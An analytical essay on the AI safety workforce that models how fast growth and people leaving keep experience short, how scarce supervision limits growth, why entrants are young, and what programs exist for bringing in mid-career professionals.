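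Better numbers may exist, since Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, mentioned newer estimates that the organization had commissioned but not published. Todd was confident, from knowing the organizations in the field, that thousands of people rather than tens of thousands work on misalignment, the danger that AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend. Until someone publishes a better count, 25% a year seems a cautious guess for recent growth and 40% a reasonable middle one.

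Research papers have multiplied much faster than people. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 34 AI safety papers at major conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, so the number doubled every year on average. Between 2023 and 2024 alone, it rose from 160 to 580. Much of this growth came from outside the organizations in the 2025 count. In a separate tally of three machine learning conferences, five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organization or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. Many of the other authors are presumably machine learning researchers who took up safety. They have little experience in AI safety, though some must have been doing research for a decade.

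Individual teams have also grown quickly. Google DeepMind's main safety teams grew by 39% in 2023 and by 37% in the first part of 2024, to between 30 and 50 people. Headcounts there have since become harder to interpret. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team used to do much of the work on severe risks from Google's models, but that many teams across the company are now involved.

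### What steady growth does to experience

If a field of 1,000 people has grown by 25% a year and nobody has left, it had 800 people a year ago, 640 two years ago and 107 ten years ago. Those 107 people now make up about 11% of the field and have at least ten years of experience. The field reached 500 people about 3.1 years ago, so that is the median tenure.

Now suppose that about 10% of people leave each year, regardless of how long they have worked in the field. Of the 107 people who were in the field ten years ago, only about 40 remain. Newcomers have replaced everyone who left, so the field still has 1,000 people, but only 4% of them have ten years' experience.

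The general formula combines the growth rate, *g*, and the exit rate, *d*. Both are continuous rates, so growth of 25% a year means *g* = ln 1.25, or about 0.22.

- The field *t* years ago was e^(−*gt*) times its present size.
- Of the people in it then, a fraction e^(−*dt*) are still in it.
- The share of today's workforce with at least *t* years in the field is therefore e^(−*gt*) × e^(−*dt*) = e^(−(*g*+*d*)*t*).

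Setting this share to one half gives a median tenure of ln 2/(*g*+*d*), which is about 0.69/(*g*+*d*).

| Growth per year | Exit rate *d* | Median tenure | Five years or more | Ten years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 3.1 years | 33% | 11% |
| 40% | 0 | 2.1 years | 19% | 3.5% |
| 25% | 0.10 | 2.1 years | 20% | 4% |
| 40% | 0.10 | 1.6 years | 11% | 1.3% |

These are illustrations, since no real field grows this smoothly, but they show that a field could train people well and still have very few veterans. They also show that losing 10% of its people each year shortens a field's median tenure about as much as raising its growth from 25% to 40%. The cause of short tenure matters because employers can try to keep people who might leave, but recent arrivals will only become experienced with time.

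Nobody has measured the exit rate for AI safety, and turnover at single employers doesn't reliably indicate it. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the firm Zeki on researchers and advanced engineers of all kinds. Google DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left, so about half of its hires replaced people who had left. Anthropic hired 22 for each departure in 2025, so fewer than 5% of its hires were replacements. But 60% of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. If safety researchers behave similarly, many change employers without leaving the field, though some may move to jobs unrelated to safety.

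The exit rate also probably varies from person to person. A fellow who finishes a program without a job offer is presumably more likely to leave than someone who has led research for eight years. If so, the same number of exits would leave more long-serving people in the field than the table suggests.

### The same arithmetic in older sciences

Demographers use this reasoning to explain why fast-growing populations are young, because each generation is larger than the one before. The historian Derek de Solla Price studied the growth of science in the 1960s. According to *Growth of global science* (2026), Price found that science had grown exponentially through the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. He wrote that if this growth continued, there would eventually be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog," and concluded that science would run out of resources in the twenty-first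 century.

Price thought that science doubled in size every 10 to 15 years. *An analysis of the abstracts presented at the annual meetings* (2007), a study of neuroscience conferences, reports that the number of life scientists employed in the United States rose from 55,000 in 1970 to 226,000 in 2000, a similar pace of about 5% a year. With an exit rate of 0.10, the model would give them a median tenure of 4.7 years, more than twice as long as in a field growing by 25%. One would therefore expect short tenure in AI safety because the field is growing unusually fast, even if its people are no more likely to leave than other scientists.

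The neuroscience study also criticized biomedical researchers for making few plans for the end of rapid growth. If AI safety stopped growing and kept an exit rate of 0.10, its median tenure would eventually rise to 6.9 years, and 37% of its people would have ten or more years of experience. This would take at least a decade. Growth might also resume. According to *Big and Small* (2010), Price thought that a science at its ceiling could reorganize or adopt a new technology and begin another exponential rise.

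### A check against the 2024 survey

In AE Studio's survey, 40% of alignment researchers had two or more years in the field, which allows a rough test of the model. The model gives that share when *g* + *d* is about 0.46, which means a median tenure of 1.5 years. Growth of 58% a year would produce this share if nobody left. So would growth of 40% with about 11% of people leaving each year, or 25% with about 21% leaving.

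A single survey of tenure can't separate these cases. Researchers who study citations face a similar problem. Papers mostly cite recent work, partly because old papers lose their relevance and partly because there are fewer of them. *The Time Dimension of Science* (2017) separates the two causes by adjusting for the number of papers available to cite from each year. *Science of science* (2022) concludes that growth alone is enough to explain one apparently puzzling trend in the age of cited papers. For AI safety, the equivalent adjustment would be to list everyone who worked in the field in, say, 2021 and find out how many still do, which would give the exit rate directly.

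The survey may also have overrepresented newcomers. If the field was growing by 25% a year with an exit rate of 0.10, 52% of researchers would have had at least two years' experience. The survey would still have found only 40% if people with less experience were about two thirds more likely to answer than everyone else. A difference of that size is easy to believe given how AE Studio recruited its respondents.

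In the steady-growth model, people in their first year always outnumber people in their second, but the survey found the reverse. With *g* + *d* at 0.46, a sample of 125 should include about 46 people in their first year and 29 in their second, whereas AE Studio's rounded percentages imply about 31 and 44. Perhaps fewer people joined in 2023 than in 2022, or perhaps complete beginners were less likely to answer because many lacked the grant funding that AE Studio required before it would make a donation.

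Uneven growth can make the model's estimate of the share of veterans badly wrong. If a field stayed at 400 people for eight years, lost nobody, and then grew to 1,000 in two years, 40% of its people would have two or more years' experience in the field, as in AE Studio's sample. That same 40% would have at least ten years' experience, whereas steady growth would leave only 1% with that much. AI safety must be much closer to steady growth, because so few people worked in it a decade ago. If there were 30 technical researchers in 2015, people with ten years' experience could make up at most 5% of the 600 in 2025.

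### How fast a field can grow and still supervise its newcomers

Growth also uses up supervision, which Teichman's interviewees found scarce. Suppose that people can supervise once they have spent *T* years in the field, and that each supervisor can guide *k* others. For everyone else to have a supervisor, at least one person in every *k* + 1 must be able to supervise. The share of people with at least *T* years' experience is e^(−(*g*+*d*)*T*), so this must be at least 1/(*k*+1). That means *g* + *d* can't exceed ln(*k*+1)/*T*.

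If it takes five years to become a supervisor and each supervisor can guide four people, at least 20% of the field must have five years' experience. That limits *g* + *d* to 0.32. With an exit rate of 0.10, the field can grow by at most about 25% a year. If it grew steadily by 40% a year, each supervisor would eventually have about eight people to guide.

The table gives the highest steady growth rate under other assumptions, again with an exit rate of 0.10.

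| People each supervisor can guide | Ready to supervise after three years | Ready after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44% | 19% |
| 4 | 55% | 25% |
| 8 | 88% | 40% |
| 18 | 141% | 63% |

Nobody knows the right number of people per supervisor. MATS had about three fellows per mentor, while Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution about a manager at Anthropic with 18 reports. In *Safety in numbers?*, Jacobs (2024) recalls a colleague's complaint that some professors had over 20 doctoral students, and responds that the total rarely exceeds 19. Some researchers also guide people they don't manage. Shah and Farquhar's team, for example, advised more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. But a quick comment on a draft takes far less time than training someone to choose research questions, so a high *k* may mean less supervision for each person.

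With four people per supervisor, cutting the time it takes to become a supervisor from five years to three raises the limit on annual growth from 25% to 55%. At the same ratio, a team that triples every year, as Kidd said Anthropic's alignment science team was doing, could supply its own supervisors only if people were ready to supervise after about a year and a half, even if nobody left. With 18 people per supervisor, they could take 2.7 years. Such a team can hire supervisors from other safety organizations, but the field as a whole can't.

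AI safety has probably been growing faster than 25% a year, so the field must be promoting people before they have five years' experience, giving each supervisor more than four people, leaving some newcomers without much guidance, or bringing in supervisors from elsewhere. Employers' accounts suggest that the first two are common.

Recruiting experienced supervisors from other fields would get around the limit, because someone new to AI safety may have supervised researchers for twenty years. If only one newcomer in ten could guide four people on arrival, and everyone else still needed five years before they could do so, the field could grow by 40% a year instead of 25%. If the experienced newcomers first needed six months to learn about AI safety, they would have to make up about one newcomer in eight to sustain the same growth. MATS thought some might need longer.

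Some people arrive with experience. Todd (2024), in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, summarized more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior people, and reported that part of the growth in AI safety came from existing groups moving into it, such as Rethink Priorities, which was starting an AI policy think tank. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) considers a far larger source, IT consulting firms, some of which employ hundreds of thousands of people. It uses LinkedIn résumés to estimate how many of their staff could do machine learning research, and work trials of several days to test their ability. A consultant who passed would still need to show that they could supervise research, which is a different skill.

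When a field stops growing, each supervisor needs only one successor, so the field can train more people than it has senior posts for. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* measures this with a "reproductive number," which is roughly the number of new PhDs for each faculty job. From 2006 to 2021, the average was 2.5 in architectural engineering and 17.3 in environmental engineering. A reproductive number of ten means a graduate has about a 10% chance of getting a faculty job. If AI safety trained thousands of juniors and then stopped growing, it could go from having too few supervisors to having too few posts for people ready to supervise.

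### Short experience and youth

Growth explains much of why people have spent so little time in AI safety, but much less of why they are young. Suppose everyone joins at 27, the median age of a MATS fellow. With growth of 40% a year and an exit rate of 0.10, the median age of the workforce would be between 28 and 29. If growth stopped and the exit rate stayed the same, the median would eventually rise by about five years, to about 34.

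Age at entry can make a much bigger difference to the median age. If everyone joined at 45, the same fast-growing field would have a median age between 46 and 47 and the same shortage of people with long experience in AI safety. The people in a new field can therefore be middle-aged, as the AI practitioners in *Method, Mind, and Morality* nearly were.

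## Why new entrants are young

Growth explains little of the workforce's youth, so the main reason must be that people join young. People in the field have blamed student outreach, older researchers' doubts about the danger, the upheaval of moving, employers' preferences and the newness of the technology. Each cause calls for a different remedy. Advertising might bring in older people who have never heard of AI safety, but it wouldn't help a parent who can't spend three months in Berkeley.

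### Outreach to students

University AI safety groups run introductory courses, invite speakers and steer their keenest members toward fellowships. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced in July 2025 that the nonprofit Kairos would take over from Open Philanthropy in funding the students who run these groups. Kairos went from supporting 15 organizers per semester to more than 100 in about two years, with only three employees for most of that time (Kairos, 2026). Its part-time research program, SPAR, received 6,000 applications for one round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier.

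A small staff can manage this because students do most of the work on campus. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes nothing on a similar scale for experienced professionals, who mostly get career advice and events. It says that someone could probably build an equivalent, but that it might not work as well because young people are easier to find. A few hundred campuses hold a large share of the able 20-year-olds in the United States, while able 45-year-olds are spread across thousands of workplaces.

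The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative reports that it received 359 applications for its introductory courses in the 2025–26 academic year and accepted about 169 people.

| Applicants | Applied | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 151 | 70 |
| Master's students | 99 | 52 |
| Doctoral students | 36 | 20 |
| Not students | 73 | 27 |

More than 15 members went on to paid fellowships or full-time jobs. One former organizer is now chief of staff at METR.

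A fifth of the applicants weren't students, although the group exists to serve a university. Nearly all of them applied in the fall, when they made up 40% of applicants to the policy course. The group accepted a third of them that semester, the same share as for everyone else. Some may have graduated only the year before, but so many applied that working people seem willing to take a course when they hear of one. Only six applied in the spring. By then the group had moved most of its places from online to in-person sessions, which may have put off people with jobs, though the spring course drew far fewer applicants of every kind.

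Student outreach still has room to grow. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students willing to start groups, counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities in July 2026. It also cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common influence on their careers.

David Moss, who helps to run the EA Survey at Rethink Priorities, thinks people make too much of this explanation. Replying to *Where Are the Older People in Our Movement?*, a 2025 discussion of age in effective altruism, he pointed out that university groups account for a small minority of the movement's recruits. Most people first hear of it in ways open to anyone, such as a friend, a book or a website. In the 2024 survey, about 8% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through a local or university group, yet the median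 age at which respondents got involved was 24. The groups' share of recruits has risen from about 3% since 2015, but the average age of new recruits has risen too. If student groups were the main reason for the movement's youth, one would expect new recruits to have become younger.

Kairos's own results also suggest a limited direct effect. It identified around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after its programs, a count it calls conservative. If the field now has 3,000 to 4,000 people and has grown by 40% a year, it has gained roughly 1,500 to 2,000 people in two years, of whom those 80 would be about 5%. The count leaves out people whom student groups influenced without Kairos's help, and many recent participants are still studying.

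Groups may matter more for turning interest into a career than for introducing people to the subject. In the 2024 EA Survey, 40.5% of highly engaged respondents said a group was important in getting them involved, compared with 19% of less engaged ones. *EA Survey 2020* found that people who had joined at about 20 were the most engaged. A student of that age has time for a discussion group and no career to give up, which would help explain why the most committed applicants are young even though people of all ages can find the same websites. These surveys cover effective altruists, though, and AI safety increasingly recruits people with no connection to that movement.

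### Sympathy by experience

Junior researchers may also find the case for AI safety more convincing. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, those with five years of experience or less saw greater risks than their seniors did from machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Marius Hobbhahn, now the head of Apollo Research, formed a similar impression as a doctoral student after talking to more than 100 academics. Some of the difference he noticed could have been politeness, since students may be less blunt with a fellow student than professors are.

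The survey's respondents also worried more about such machines if they had thought a lot about them or had taken their first degree in North America. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the opposite regional pattern in a larger survey from 2023, with a median probability of human extinction from AI of 10% among researchers with first degrees from Asia and 5% among those with first degrees from North America or Europe. The two regional comparisons use different questions, which may be enough to explain the reversal. The gap between junior and senior researchers could be just as sensitive to wording.

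The link between concern and having thought about the subject looks more reliable. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought about the question a lot gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. Field found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Among the machine learning researchers whom Vael Gates interviewed in 2022, only 39% had heard of AI alignment. Senior researchers may therefore be less sympathetic partly because they trained before anyone taught the subject, in which case explaining it to them would help. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

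For technical research, the makeup of the profession probably matters more than any difference in sympathy. Among the published AI researchers Dreksler and colleagues surveyed in 2024, 42% of those who gave an academic rank were doctoral students, and 36% were assistant, associate or full professors. Only 11% of all the researchers surveyed were over 45, compared with half of the members of the public in the same study.

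If AI safety recruited at random from these researchers, 68% of its recruits would be 35 or younger. If researchers in that age group were one and a half times as likely to join as older ones, the share would rise to 76%. Even a large difference in sympathy would therefore add only eight percentage points. That difference can't explain why so many entrants are in their twenties rather than their early thirties, which depends more on when in their training people join.

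Researchers who sympathize with AI safety also may not move into it. Some of Gates's interviewees thought alignment was important and intended to work on it, while others felt unqualified. A professor with six doctoral students and a grant on computer vision might agree with every argument and still have years of obligations to finish before changing fields.

### Three months away from home

A typical fellowship requires about three months of full-time work in one of a few cities. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had a record 74 people in its full-time, three-month fellowship in 2025 and, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, ran cohorts in both London and Washington for the first time. Adding a second city helps people who live near it, but everyone else still has to move, and may have to move again for a job.

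A 25-year-old who rents a room can move away for a three-month fellowship fairly easily, but a 45-year-old may have to persuade an employer to hold a job open and a partner to look after the children alone, or else take the family along. MATS offers its fellows free housing, but that doesn't solve the problem of a child's schooling. Older fellows may also have fewer years to recover if no job follows.

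Lower pay makes switching careers harder for older people. Commenters on *Where Are the Older People in Our Movement?* mentioned parents who would feel they were taking money from their children, and people who haven't saved enough for retirement and can't take a pay cut when they need to be saving.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly such testimony. Nobody has published how many people over 40 turn down a fellowship, or decide not to apply, because of where it takes place. Kairos has noticed more people making risky moves into the field, including some who left well-paid jobs in other industries to retrain quickly, and attributes this to a stronger sense of urgency. Those people may have had fewer dependents than most, but their choices show that more people will accept the sacrifices that moving requires when they think the danger is close.

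Some older people may stay away because they expect to be out of place. One contributor to the 2025 discussion imagined them seeing a room of people in their twenties and leaving. The original poster had guessed that people at a large effective altruism conference in California that February were in their mid-twenties on average. Someone with data from the feedback survey replied that the mean age of respondents was 30. People can evidently think a crowd is younger than it is, and that impression would deter older visitors as much as an accurate one.

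### Commitment or experience

Employers' hiring choices affect the age of new entrants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that employers filling senior operations jobs mostly have to choose between junior candidates who are committed to the mission and experienced ones who are not.

The case for hiring junior people is that an employer can teach someone to run a budget but can't easily make them care whether the work reduces the danger from AI. Commitment matters most when nobody can measure results. A manager at a shoe company who doesn't care about shoes will still notice falling sales, but a program manager at an AI safety nonprofit can fill every place on a course and please every participant without improving safety. A senior person with the wrong goals can also do more harm than a junior one because they have more authority and less supervision.

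Some hiring managers in the field reject this order of priorities. They argue that employers mostly don't need to test for commitment, because anyone who applies for an obscure job at a nonprofit salary has already shown some, and that testing for it again loses good candidates for little benefit. This argument is weaker for AI companies, which pay well, and it has probably become somewhat weaker in general as AI safety has become better known.

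The two camps might agree more often if employers distinguished caring about the problem from knowing the field. A hospital administrator who worries about AI every night may not use the vocabulary interviewers expect, because she has never read the forums, while a 23-year-old who has spent two years in a student group will use it fluently whether or not they care about the problem.

The signs of commitment that employers look for are also harder for older people to show. A 50-year-old contributor to *Where Are the Older People in Our Movement?*, who had discovered effective altruism at 40, listed volunteering, conferences, retreats and pledges to donate, all of which are difficult for people with family responsibilities. The contributor had found work through contacts and invitations before first applying for a job in their late forties, and thought that timed work trials favored quick thinking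 over accumulated knowledge. Other experienced candidates had complained of being invited to apply and then having to start at the first stage like everyone else. The contributor worked at Successif, a nonprofit that helps experienced professionals with these difficulties, so had probably heard more bad stories than good ones.

Assumptions about other professions can also narrow a search. In a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, someone with more than 20 years in public health recalled that several people had dismissed former government employees as too rigid and rule-bound. The commenter replied that public health staff must constantly act on new problems with too little information, which is close to what AI safety organizations say they want.

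Personal connections are the most common way into operations and management jobs, and they tend to reproduce the age of the existing staff, since 28-year-olds mostly know people of about their own age. Employers have reason to rely on referrals, because some open hiring rounds brought in few suitable people and applicants can now produce polished letters with AI in minutes. But one organization hired a senior professional with no background in AI safety to deal with outside institutions, and found that this person learned enough within weeks and made the organization much more efficient. One case is little evidence of how outside hires do on average, but it does show that an employer who always requires prior involvement in AI safety will sometimes reject the best candidate.

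*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the views of 59 people invited to a summit in February 2026, where attendees broadly agreed that a shortage of talent limits the field more than a shortage of money. One respondent thought it much more important to recruit experienced people, who could lead organizations and bring in experienced contacts, than to recruit more juniors. This respondent also thought that most fellowships served as internship programs for the AI companies. It is unclear how many of the other 58 agreed. A critic of the survey objected that the organizers had chosen guests partly because they shared certain views, and guessed that these guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

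### Whether new technology cancels experience

Another argument is that long experience has less value in AI safety than in other fields. Today's AI agents did not exist two years ago, so a 24-year-old who has used them every day for six months may be as expert as anyone at supervising them. A similar argument applies to strategy. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* quotes Jake Mendel as writing that Coefficient Giving's approach to technical grants was underdeveloped and that even junior grantmakers could help develop it.

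Kairos's estimates seem to support this. When it started in 2024, it estimated that its most promising participants would take one to three years to make a useful contribution. By 2026 it had cut that to five to nine months. However, it thinks this is mainly because people feel more urgency and switch to full-time work sooner, not because they need less skill. The estimate also covers only the strongest participants, such as the top tenth of people in SPAR, and Kairos used it to explain why it would expand its work with students.

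Even if the tools are equally new to everyone, that doesn't explain why employers end up with young people. A 50-year-old and a 25-year-old would start with the same knowledge of the tools, and the older one would still have whatever else they know. The young have an advantage only if they learn the tools faster, spend more time with them or cost less to hire. They may well do all three, but those differences, rather than the newness of the tools, would then explain why employers hire them.

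Employers' recent experience mostly contradicts this argument, since Teichman's interviewees found that experienced engineers got more out of AI tools than junior ones did. The argument is probably strongest for narrow tasks, such as finding prompts that make a new model misbehave, where a few weeks of persistence can be more useful than a long career. It applies least to supervising people, which has changed much less.

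### Courses and fellowships for experienced people

A few programs have tried to remove one or another of these obstacles, and their results offer a partial test of the explanations.

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) let people train without moving. It taught ARENA's machine learning material in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025, in full-day Saturday sessions over 14 weeks, so participants could keep their jobs and stay with their families. The organizers accepted 21 of 46 applicants, and 19 finished. To discourage dropouts, they took a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and returned 165 to everyone who completed the course. Participants studied for about three and a half hours a week outside the sessions, and on average estimated that they would have had a 42% chance of completing the material alone.

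By the time the organizers reported, one participant had accepted a place in a research program and three others had found part-time work in AI safety. Four out of 19 is a respectable result soon after a course that only prepares people for further training. None of the four had a full-time job in the field, but part-time work may be what someone with a mortgage needs to try it out.

TARA is a limited test of age. Its participants included full-time software engineers, academic researchers, and students up to master's level, but the organizers reported neither ages nor separate results for students and professionals. They also had no comparison group, so the four participants who found opportunities might have found them anyway. Asking the 25 people they turned down what they were doing a year later would have provided a rough comparison.

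TARA cost about 900 Australian dollars per participant, and one more place would have added less than half of that. A larger version would cost more per participant, because volunteers did much of the organizing and the rooms were free. Still, teaching people near their homes at weekends is evidently cheap. If student outreach costs less, it must be mainly because students are easier to find, but TARA attracted its 46 applicants within about seven weeks of announcing the program.

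PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, recruits researchers from other sciences and pairs them with AI safety mentors. Most recruits have a doctorate or are working toward one. The 2024 fellowship had 12 participants and asked for the usual long stay, from June to September in London. The organizers reported that these fellows were more senior on average than the 2023 fellows and produced more finished research. Six of the eight mentors who rated the results gave them at least seven out of ten.

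The fellows included Matthew Clarke, who moved into AI safety from biomedical research, and Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, who used mathematics to study how neural networks learn. Liokumovich may later supervise doctoral students in AI safety, and one professor who does that could provide more supervision than several new graduates. Another fellow, Agustín Martínez Suñé, received a postdoctoral job offer.

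These moves suggest that a three-month residency doesn't exclude every established scientist. The dates fall in the university summer, when many academics aren't teaching, so the program may suit a professor much better than a hospital manager or a civil servant. PIBBSS also reported that projects in 2024 dealt more with current AI systems than those in 2023, which is some evidence against the idea that seniority keeps people away from new technology.

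PIBBSS credits the fellows' seniority for the better research, but in the same year it also moved the program to an office full of AI safety researchers, lengthened the residency and hired a dedicated director. Any of these changes could have improved the results. PIBBSS published no ages, and someone who finished a doctorate at 28 would count as senior by its standards even without ten years of work experience.

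Successif and High Impact Professionals work with people much later in their careers. Successif advises mid-career and senior professionals who want to work on AI risk. High Impact Professionals runs an accelerator program for experienced people who want to use their careers to do more good, in AI or elsewhere. One older participant praised it for making people of all ages feel welcome. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists both among the organizations that bring experienced people into the field, but gives no figures for how many of their clients found jobs. A placement rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because people who seek advice are already more determined than most of their peers. To measure their effect, the services would need to compare clients with similar people who applied when no adviser was free.

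### Accounts by people who tried

Personal accounts show where experienced people get stuck, but not how often. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer and developer, describes trying to move into the field. Marais became concerned in late 2025 after watching a recommended video about a forecast of rapid AI progress, made the move a priority, and was still trying the following June. A communications executive with more than 20 years of experience found the field through online talks and the same forecast. After going to BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours, Successif and a career bootcamp, the executive was asking an adviser for introductions to anyone who had made a similar move.

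Neither of them came through a university group or needed persuading that AI was dangerous. General outreach had reached them, and they were receptive. They lacked a next step that led to a job, which suggests that employers and training routes are the obstacle, at least for people outside research.

Others have succeeded. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* describes someone who was a school principal in Abu Dhabi for ten years, worked in program evaluation in London, and then moved into a full-time advisory role in AI safety over about a year. People who get in are more likely to write guides than those still looking, who are more likely to write complaints. The most useful people to hear from would be those who gave up after two rejections and went back to their old jobs, but they probably wrote nothing.

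Better evidence may come from Kairos, which plans workshops for mid-career people as part of a $50 million expansion. Its existing workshops have had about 30 people each, and Kairos considers them the best way it knows to get people who already understand AI safety working on it full-time. Kairos is also testing a shared database of program participants and job applicants, with their consent. If the database records years of work experience and includes people whom programs rejected, it could show whether 45-year-olds who get a place are more likely to end up in the field than similar applicants who are turned down.
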